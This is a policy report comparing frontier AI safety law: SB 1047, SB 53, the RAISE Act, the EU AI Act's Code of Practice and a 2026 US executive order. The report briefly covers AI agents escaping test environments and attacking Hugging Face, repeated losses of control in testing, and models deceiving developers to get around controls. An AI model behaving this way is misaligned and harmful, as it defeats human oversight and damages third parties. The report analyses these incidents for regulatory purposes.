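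The shutdown duty was much easier to test. Before training began, a developer needed the ability to "promptly" stop the training, the model and every derivative under its control. An inspector could order a drill and time it. If the switch is outside the model, the result doesn't depend on what the model writes. "Promptly" would have needed a specific time limit, but that would have been a small addition. The duty did not extend to copies outside the developer's control, so a company that had released its model for public download would not have had to recall it. The protocol had to describe the conditions for using the switch, but when to use it remained a matter of judgement.

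### Could a developer know what would comply?

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047 amid concerns that it might hamper innovation, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

Some critics complained that developers could not know in advance what would comply. The bill did not specify how many test prompts to run, how many hours to spend attacking the model, or what result counted as a pass. A developer might learn what "reasonable" meant only when a judge ruled on it, possibly after a disaster, when any precaution it had skipped would look obvious. This uncertainty mattered because the fines were large. A violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could bring a fine of 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model above the bill's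 $100 million threshold, those fines would be at least $10 million and $30 million.

The usual reply is that negligence law has always worked this way. As the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis of an earlier draft of the bill, the state's Civil Code already makes people liable for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care. Surgeons and lorry drivers work under that duty without an official list of everything it requires. A developer whose model helped someone poison a city could be sued for negligence whether or not SB 1047 became law.

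The reply is right that the duty was not new, but it understates how much help surgeons get in interpreting it. They have textbooks, professional bodies and a long record of decided cases. Frontier developers had a few years of practice at a handful of companies and almost no relevant precedent. They couldn't be sure of complying by copying their rivals, either, because a court can find that a whole industry has been too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The American judge Learned Hand did so in a 1932 case about the tugboat *T.J. Hooper*. He held tug owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug owners did not supply radios then.

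The complaint is strongest against the ban on release. Negligence cases usually begin with an injury, and the court can ask what would have prevented it. Under the ban, a developer would have had to decide whether the risk was unreasonable before anything had gone wrong.

### The Hand formula

Hand returned to the question in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was away. He expressed the duty of care as a comparison. If B is the cost (or burden) of a precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss it would cause, the owner owes the precaution when

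> B < P × L.

Strictly, P should be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of harm. Courts seldom put figures into the formula, and juries usually hear about a "reasonably careful person" instead, but the formula is the best-known attempt to explain what such a person would do.

Suppose an extra round of safety testing costs $5 million. The table shows the most a developer would have to spend under the formula, given different probabilities and losses.

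| Probability that the testing prevents the loss | Loss of $1 billion | Loss of $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $10 million | $1 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100,000 | $10 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $1,000 | $100,000 |

The formula requires the developer to do the testing in both cases in the top row, only for the larger loss in the middle row, and in neither case in the bottom row. A court therefore has to know roughly which row applies before it can use the formula. Barges had broken loose often enough to give people a sense of the likelihood, but an AI catastrophe has no comparable record.

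Past releases don't narrow the range enough. If developers had released 50 frontier models without a catastrophe, and the releases were independent and equally risky, the calculation for clean test runs would give a 95% upper bound of 5.8% on the chance of catastrophe per release. For a loss of $1 billion, the expected loss could then be anything from almost nothing to $58 million, a range that includes the $5 million cost of the round of testing. The assumption of equal risk is also doubtful, since the next model will probably be more capable than the previous 50. A failure rate from jailbreak testing isn't enough by itself to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, which also depends on how many people try to cause one, whether the model's answers are good enough to help them, and what other obstacles they face.

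The formula can still give clear answers about cheap precautions, because a court only needs to know whether P is above B/L. Restricting an agent's account might cost $50,000. If the potential loss is $1 billion, the developer owes that precaution when its chance of preventing the loss is above 1 in 20,000, and a court might accept that the chance is that high without a precise estimate. A six-month release delay that costs $2 billion is much harder to judge. If the potential loss is $100 billion, the break-even probability is 2%, and well-informed people disagree about whether the real risk is above that.

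### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, from a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the law professor Louis Kaplow argued that they differ mainly in when someone works out what the law requires. Lawmakers do most of this for a rule before people act, while a court does it for a standard afterwards, so anyone who wants to comply with a standard has to predict what the court will decide.

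Rules therefore cost more to write, while standards cost more to follow and enforce. Kaplow concluded that rules tend to be cheaper overall when the same situation comes up often. Millions of drivers use the same roads every day, so a legislature can study safe speeds once instead of leaving each driver to work them out. Frontier AI has few developers, and their models differ and change quickly. Kaplow's reasoning favours a standard here, since a test that took years to write might apply to only a few releases before becoming obsolete.

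Courts clarify standards such as reasonable care by deciding cases, but SB 1047 was meant to prevent the catastrophes that would produce those cases. The bill partly addressed this problem. It would have let the state seek an injunction without waiting for an injury. It would also have required developers to consider guidance from the US AI Safety Institute and other bodies, so officials could have specified in advance some of what reasonable care required. But developers would not have had to follow the guidance, and following it would not have guaranteed compliance.

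### What Newsom objected to

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to the bill's threshold based on computing power and cost, which was one of its clearest parts. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, so regulating only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic uses, regardless of whether anyone deployed it in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He didn't mention the vagueness of reasonable care.

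These are familiar complaints about simple rules. A speed limit restricts a skilled driver on an empty road and lets a bad driver go too fast in fog. Kaplow would have blamed the simplicity, since a legislature can also write a rule with different limits for different conditions. Newsom did not list such conditions, but he wanted regulation informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

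Newsom wrote that consequences for bad actors "must be clear and enforceable", but he did not claim that SB 1047 failed on this point. Earlier that month he had warned that the bill would have a "chilling effect on the industry", according to TheWrap's *Newsom Vetoes Artificial Intelligence ‘Safety’ Bill*. Such an effect could come from uncertainty about the law or from a clear duty that is expensive to meet.

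### SB 53 and the developer's own rules

After the veto, Newsom brought in a group of experts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which they produced, recommended an approach it called "trust but verify", and the legislature passed SB 53 a few months later. SB 53 kept a threshold of 10^26 operations, similar to the part of SB 1047 that Newsom had criticised, but dropped the general duty of reasonable care, although he had not objected to it.

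In place of that duty, SB 53 requires a large developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework describes how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce the risk, and how it considers both before releasing the model. If the company violates the framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The company can change the framework, but must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

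This largely answers the complaint about not knowing what would comply, since the developer writes the requirements itself, but it also rewards vague drafting. Suppose one company promises to withhold any model that expert attackers can break within 100 hours, and another promises "appropriate testing by qualified experts". The attorney general could prove a breach by the first company but would struggle to prove one by the second, even if the second had tested far less. SB 53 has no equivalent to SB 1047's requirement that a developer's protocol be specific enough for an outsider to check.

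Legislators also dropped a provision that would have let the attorney general make rules about the law's definitions, which might have filled in some details. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the final version instead has the Department of Technology advise the legislature on changes. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on whistleblowers, press reports and the attorney general's suspicions.

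The case for SB 53 is that nobody knew enough in 2025 to write better requirements. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy. Companies hold most of the expertise, so under the law they choose their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims. Once several companies have published their methods, courts could eventually judge reasonable care by comparing a defendant's precautions with those of its peers.

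However, Singer and colleagues list some basic questions California still has to settle a year after passing the law, including which companies it should cover, how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. If a company's framework is so general that the company cannot violate it, the framework would provide little of the evidence the law is meant to collect.

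The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. SB 53 treats a loss of control as a "critical safety incident" if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. SB 1047 would have covered more near misses, because it counted autonomous behaviour that no user had requested if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

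### New York's RAISE Act

The first text of New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, also prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the ban. The amended law instead follows SB 53 in requiring a published framework. It takes effect in January 2027 (Tam, 2026, *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*).

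| | Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Deadline for incident reports | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes | 72 hours | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% |
| RAISE Act, first text | Yes | 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million |
| SB 53 | No | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, as amended | No | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |

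The amended RAISE Act sets stricter deadlines than SB 53, but neither law sets a general legal limit on risk. A developer that follows an inadequate framework and reports honestly can comply with both. Illinois's law, SB 315, adds annual compliance audits from 2028.

### Older law and new proposals in California

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state relied on older, broader law, alleging a public nuisance and violations of the Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Attorney General Rob Bonta compared AI models with cars and toys, which companies must not build or test "without proper safeguards", as NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports. "Proper" is as open to interpretation as "reasonable", so even without SB 1047 a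 developer may have to persuade a court that it was careful enough.

The case also shows where such standards work best. NPR reports that OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. A court in a negligence case could treat that as evidence of carelessness without estimating the probability of a catastrophe, especially if monitoring was cheap. OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the lawsuit singled the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. As a legal defence, that argument would conflict with Hand's ruling on the tugboats.

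The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more often than it had disclosed publicly. This doesn't establish that OpenAI broke SB 53, because incident reports under that law go to the state, not the public, and an escape that injured nobody may not have been reportable.

Two days after the suit, Newsom published recommendations from a new expert panel. The panel proposed that the state, not the companies, set baseline safety standards, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that the panel would also broaden incident reporting and shorten the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. Developers would have to show they can shut down their models, and officials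 could order them to do so. SB 1047 had included a shutdown requirement two years earlier, but it did not let officials order an immediate shutdown. The legislature would have to turn the recommendations into law. If it does, someone will have to write the baseline standards, a task SB 53 left to developers.

### The duty of care returns in Congress

Reasonable care returned at the federal level in September 2026, when Senate negotiators were discussing a "duty of care" that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The negotiators, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, were also considering letting the government block unsafe models and letting companies challenge those blocks in federal court.

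A few days later, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary might also be able to request proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test its products. Officials would then have to decide what was reasonable before an accident happened. Developers would get answers earlier than in an ordinary negligence suit, where a court decides afterwards, and Congress would not have to write a test into the statute. But officials would face the same unknown probabilities as a judge applying the Hand formula. If they blocked a release, a court might have to review their decision with no injury to examine.

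The proposal's prospects were poor that autumn because President Trump suggested he would not sign new AI rules. Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November, and Cruz said he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the shape of any federal legislation is still unclear.

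The September proposal would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. Developers might then have had to meet a federal duty with no settled content, instead of following frameworks they had written themselves. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators had published no text, and Reuters could not immediately determine what would qualify as "reasonable".

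## Acceptable risk and missing standards: the EU AI Act

The European Union has had a binding law on frontier models, the AI Act, since 2024, but it is no more specific than the American texts about how safe a model must be. EU legislators left developers and standards bodies to work out what its central words, "acceptable" and "appropriate", mean in practice. In 2026 they postponed part of the Act because the standards were late.

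### Models and systems

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025). A language model that can write, translate and program is a general-purpose model, while a product that uses the model to rank job applicants is a high-risk AI system. The Act calls the company that puts either on the market its provider.

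Providers have extra duties for models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. *Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to evaluate these models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include adversarial testing, or red-teaming, and the provider must document it. An inspector could easily check that the provider ran the attacks and kept records. But the article sets no score, failure rate or number of attempts, so it doesn't define what result would make a model unfit for release.

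High-risk systems include those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. They must go through a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before they reach the market. For most of these uses, the provider does the check itself. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in these respects throughout the system's life. Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable".

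Neither article requires a system that never fails. Article 9 requires providers to test against "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance, so its drafters evidently expected some failures. A non-deterministic system can comply because its answers may be right equally often even if their wording changes every day. The Act is vague about the threshold itself, which it leaves the provider to choose.

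Article 15 also requires providers to state their accuracy figures in the instructions for use, and that duty is testable. If the maker of a hiring tool claims 95% accuracy, an authority can check the claim by running 1,000 representative applications through the tool, but no experiment can show whether 95% is appropriate for deciding who gets an interview.

### The Code of Practice, step by step

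For models with systemic risk, the main guide to compliance is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and Matthias Samwald chaired the drafting of its Safety and Security chapter. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models. The Code is voluntary, but under Article 55 a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission that it has another adequate means of complying.

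Under the Code, as under California's SB 53, each developer writes its own framework. METR's (2025) template, based mainly on the chapter, covers the steps in order, from identifying risks to deciding whether to accept them.

| Step | What the provider does | What a third party could test |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Assesses four named risks and looks for others | Whether it covered the four, but not whether it looked hard enough for others |
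| Evaluation | Tests the model for each risk | Whether it ran the tests and whether the results hold up when repeated |
| Risk tiers | Defines measurable levels, based mainly on capability | Which tier the model has reached, if the definition names a test and a score |
| Acceptance decision | Decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, and goes ahead only if so | Whether it followed its own criteria, but not whether they are strict enough |
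| Safety margin | Allows for errors and later changes | Whether it kept to the margin, if it gave a number |
| Similar models | Compares the model with one already judged safe | Whether the benchmark scores are as close as it claims |

The four named risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. For each one, the provider sets tiers such as "can break into a small company's network without human help". At least one tier must describe something the model cannot yet do, so the provider commits to a definition before a model reaches it. METR's template also has a section for estimating when future models will reach that tier.

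A model that reaches a tier can still be acceptable, because its provider can argue that safeguards keep the risk low even though the underlying model is dangerous. The decision therefore depends on measuring both what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold up. Safeguards are harder to measure, since even Anthropic's best classifiers gave different results against different attackers.

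The safety margin is meant to cover weak testing, improvements after release and safeguards that attackers get around. Suppose a provider sets a tier at solving 50% of a collection of hacking tasks and adopts a five-point margin, so it acts at 45%. If a model solves 40 out of 100 tasks, the 95% upper bound on its true success rate is about 49%. Sampling error alone could therefore use up the margin, leaving nothing to cover better hacking tools that appear after release or testers' failure to bring out the model's full ability. A margin can be tested only if the provider states it as a number, and that number is meaningful only if the test is large enough.

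The easier path is for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. If the new model's benchmark scores are no higher than the old one's, and the provider knows of no other reason to expect more risk, it can skip some of the work, including evaluation by outside experts. This is reasonable for a minor update, and comparing two models doesn't require an absolute failure rate. However, the comparison is sound only if the ranking holds outside the benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra ranked in a different order on different tests of misbehaviour, so a provider could qualify for the easier path on one benchmark and not on another.

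The chapter's most important standard for testing is relative. According to the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), appropriate measures will often mean "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk. That exception requires the same unattainable certainty as SB 1047's early draft, but it causes fewer problems here because a provider that can't meet the condition can use the best methods available.

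A "state of the art" requirement has the advantage of becoming stricter as testing methods improve, without an amendment to the law. If one developer shows that 500 hours of expert attacks find flaws that 50 hours miss, the others can no longer justify stopping at 50. An outside expert could judge compliance by comparing providers' methods, but that comparison doesn't show whether the methods are adequate for the risk. Every developer could comply by using the best available test, even if it missed half of all dangerous capabilities.

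### What a harmonised standard does

EU product laws usually state a broad requirement and leave the details to a harmonised standard, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes as a translation of legal requirements into technical specifications. For example, the law requires that toys not choke small children, and the European standard specifies a small metal cylinder for testing them. A toy for children under three fails if a part of it fits entirely inside the cylinder, and two inspectors will nearly always agree on the result.

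A company doesn't have to follow the standard, but if it does, the law presumes that it meets the requirements the standard covers. An authority that disagrees has to show why. The presumption applies only after the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirms that the Code of Practice doesn't carry this presumption, although providers may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance.

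In 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for high-risk systems by the end of April 2025. The request covered ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The bodies gave the work to their joint committee, JTC 21. The committee is not preparing a harmonised standard for frontier models as such under this request, so only the Code describes how providers of those models can meet the Act's requirements.

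| Standard | Subject | Stage reached | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Harmonised since 14 October 2026 | Process |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Out for comment since May 2026 | Process |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Out for comment since 28 May 2026 | Mainly what the system records |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Project began 4 August 2026 | Possibly performance |
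| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project began 4 August 2026 | Possibly performance |

The only standard with legal effect is EN 18286, according to the tracker Digital Policy Alert. It covers how a company organises, documents and controls its work. An auditor can check whether a company has a procedure for testing its product and follows it. But a company with excellent procedures can still sell an inaccurate product, and the auditor could pass it without running the software. This makes it hard to accept the claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that the standard "changes everything".

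Of the draft standards, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) comes closest to defining acceptable risk. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and has chapters on test plans, testing in real-world conditions and evaluating the remaining risk. An auditor could check that the provider wrote down its criteria and applied them.

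Like the EU AI Act, the international risk management standard for medical devices leaves the manufacturer to decide what risk is acceptable, because no single figure could suit both a thermometer and a heart valve. But heart valve makers have decades of clinical records, and an outside body usually reviews their reasoning. The maker of a hiring tool may have no such records or outside review.

A pass mark would be most natural for accuracy and robustness, but the standards on these subjects are the furthest behind. The *AI trustworthiness framework* project pages of DIN, Germany's standards institute, date both projects to 4 August 2026, two days after the first high-risk duties were originally due to apply. Work on both subjects had started earlier in a combined draft, which DIN still lists as "Accuracy and robustness", although the abstract now describes a standard on transparency.

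Even the finished accuracy standard may not set a minimum level of accuracy. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives its scope as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector. It would be hard to find a figure that suited both exam marking and border control, so the committee may specify only how to measure accuracy and let providers choose the level. That would still help, because a claim of 95% accuracy could at least mean the same thing for two hiring tools. It would not settle what rate is acceptable, which Levy and Perl's proposed statistical certificate is meant to do.

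### Why the standards are late

iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives 12 February 2025 as the date by which the logging draft should have gone out for comment. It went out on 28 May 2026, more than fifteen months late, and logging is one of the easier subjects. The newsletter adamleonsmith blames the complexity of the work, thin resources, requirements with no international precedent, and the need for agreement within one of the largest and most diverse committees in European standardisation.

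In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up their work on standards. Their members normally hold a formal vote on a standard after a public consultation. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary procedure in which a draft that does well in the consultation skips that vote, and the committee deals with any comments in the next edition. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned the change could undermine consensus.

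That is a real drawback because a harmonised standard has legal consequences although no parliament votes on its text, so its legitimacy depends largely on who helped draft it. The process drew further criticism in November 2026, when the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for it to be more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

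### The 2026 postponement

The EU delayed the high-risk duties because standards and other guidance were late and member states had failed to set up their national authorities in time, according to the preamble of the amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation moved the duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had also cited the late standards when she proposed the delay. "This is not about backing down from the rules," she said, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*.

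TRT World also mentions reports that large American and European technology companies had lobbied for looser rules, and that Washington had raised concerns. The official explanation is still believable because the drafts were so late, but that doesn't show that the standards would have caused the delay without the lobbying.

The new dates may also be too early. CEN and CENELEC said in October 2025 that the consultation on EN 18286 would open within weeks, and the standard gained legal effect about a year later. At that pace, drafts on accuracy and robustness would have had to go out for comment by about December 2026 to be ready for December 2027. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will begin even if the standards are not finished.

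The Omnibus delayed the rules that relied on formal standards but did not postpone Article 55. Providers of frontier models had no harmonised standard either, but they did have the Code, a voluntary document written in nine months, and the EU enforced Article 55 on that basis.

The Omnibus also added a ban that shows how EU legislators write guardrail requirements. From 2 December 2026, providers may not sell systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. For a general image generator, the preamble limits the ban to cases where such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood.

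This is more testable than Article 55 because it defines failure fairly precisely. An inspector can test a generator by trying to produce such an image. But if the generator produces a forbidden image once in 1,000 attempts, an inspector who tries 3,000 times should expect about three. Regulators and courts still have to decide whether that makes the outcome "reproducible" and whether one in 1,000 is a sufficient reduction.

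### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can restrict access to a model and that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The higher figure applies, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined €600 million. By comparison, the maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

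The AI Office sent its first requests for information that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data, and separately asked developers of advanced models about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Virkkunen later said the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms she did not name, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

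On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from their test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports Virkkunen as saying that the companies had been filing incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) notes that the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor.

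Even without a pass mark, the Commission can investigate whether a company hired outside evaluators, monitored its agents or reported an escape, because these are factual questions about conduct. Mondaq explains that if the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure test environments for these evaluations. As of early December, no fine or forced withdrawal of a model under these powers was publicly known.

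An official evaluation would make the missing threshold harder to avoid. If the Commission found that a model had reached a tier its provider said it had not, the Commission would have a clear case. But if it found the provider's report accurate and the tier too lenient, it would have to argue without an official figure that the provider had failed to control systemic risk.

### Who sets the pass mark

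Supporters of the Code can reasonably argue that nobody else could have written better thresholds, because developers know the most about their models and the tests change too quickly for legislation. A 2024 law with a fixed list of hacking tasks would have been obsolete by 2026, when models were solving tasks that nobody had thought to include. Under the Code, a provider can replace a test that has become too easy. AI Frontiers welcomed the Code for turning high-level requirements into concrete standards.

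The Code is also stricter than SB 53, which lets a company promise little more than "appropriate testing". The Code requires tiers to be measurable, and providers must justify their decisions in reports to the AI Office, which can ask for more evidence and run its own tests.

However, a measurable tier is not necessarily a strict one. Suppose one company sets its biological tier at helping a novice complete any single difficult step in making a weapon, and another sets it at helping a novice complete the whole process without other assistance. A third party could test a model against either definition. The same model could exceed the first and fall well short of the second, so the company with the laxer definition would release its model sooner. A company can also redefine a tier as its models approach it. It may do so for scientific reasons, but an outsider would find it hard to tell these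 from commercial ones.

Disclosure incentives make this worse. Virkkunen told the German news agency dpa that a company should not put a system it calls very dangerous on the market. The advice is reasonable, but a company that expects regulators to act on it has a reason to choose a threshold its model will not reach.

The AI Office could limit this by comparing providers. It receives reports from all the companies that signed the chapter, so it can see when one has a much laxer tier than the rest and ask why. This would work only if the companies measured the same things in similar ways, but at present they choose their own tests and harnesses. The Commission could use its new test environments to run a common set of tests on every model, and companies could still add their own.

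In November 2026 three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complained in an open letter that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. Uuk reports that they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Verification would catch a company that misreported its score, but not one whose accurate score was judged against a lenient threshold.

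## Tests with unpublished thresholds: the US executive order of June 2026

Under the EU's Code of Practice, each developer of a frontier model chooses its own danger thresholds and reports them to the regulator. A US executive order of June 2026 gives a similar choice to the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, and classifies the testing process. An American developer therefore can't choose a lenient threshold or look up the one the NSA uses.

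### What the order provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer may never learn its model's result.

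The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company can use it to ask whether a model is covered, to give the government access for up to 30 days, and to help choose the "trusted partners" who receive the model early. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the public may wait longer. The rejected May draft allowed 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and some industry officials had pushed for 14. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) notes that the administration reportedly considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea. The signed order states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

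Only the sharing is voluntary. Breaking Defense (2026) points out that developers can't opt out of the NSA's assessments. It quotes Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, who says that being labelled a covered frontier model "isn't voluntary at all". A developer that disagrees with the label can't use the order to challenge it in court, because the order creates no enforceable rights.

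The order's threshold measures how dangerous a model could be, not whether it is safe to release. Under the order's wording, two models with equal hacking ability would get the same label even if one refused every request to attack a network and the other always complied. The order sets no maximum failure rate for guardrails, and the label does not trigger a ban. The order also has no benchmark for biological weapons or loss of control.

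Measuring capability answers Newsom's complaint about SB 1047, since a small specialised model that is good at hacking could be covered. But a developer has to ask the US government whether its model is covered. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this classified process with the EU's public criteria. A company can calculate before training whether a model will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations.

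### What is known of the August framework

A White House official told Semafor that the agencies had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). Officials briefed the leading developers three days later but did not publish the document.

Most of what is public comes from unnamed sources. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told her that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" had a clear definition. If that is right, publishing the framework would not by itself make it testable, because readers would still disagree about which models it covers.

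Officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. This is sensible, since results from an early version may not apply to the product. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and the company's employees have limited access. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, appear to be outside the framework. Nolan notes that this leaves out the Chinese models that worry Washington most.

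CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that companies did not have to publish their results or even disclose that they had taken part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra.

The order gives no formal role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. The lead agencies must consult the commerce secretary through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, but the order doesn't name the centre. According to BGR, the May draft didn't include the commerce secretary in the consultation. CAISI nevertheless tests models and their guardrails, and Semafor expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way. Nolan reports that several officials, not a single agency, will run the reviews, so it is unclear whether any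 decision depends on CAISI's findings.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, and seven weeks before the framework was due, the government restricted a model that was already on sale. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of cybersecurity partners. They share an underlying model, but Fable has stronger guardrails.

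| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts access by foreign nationals, and Anthropic suspends both models for everyone |
| 26 June | The department lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

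The government used export controls, which normally restrict sales abroad. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a letter that arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June, cited national security authorities and gave no specific details of the concern. The directive also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for all users.

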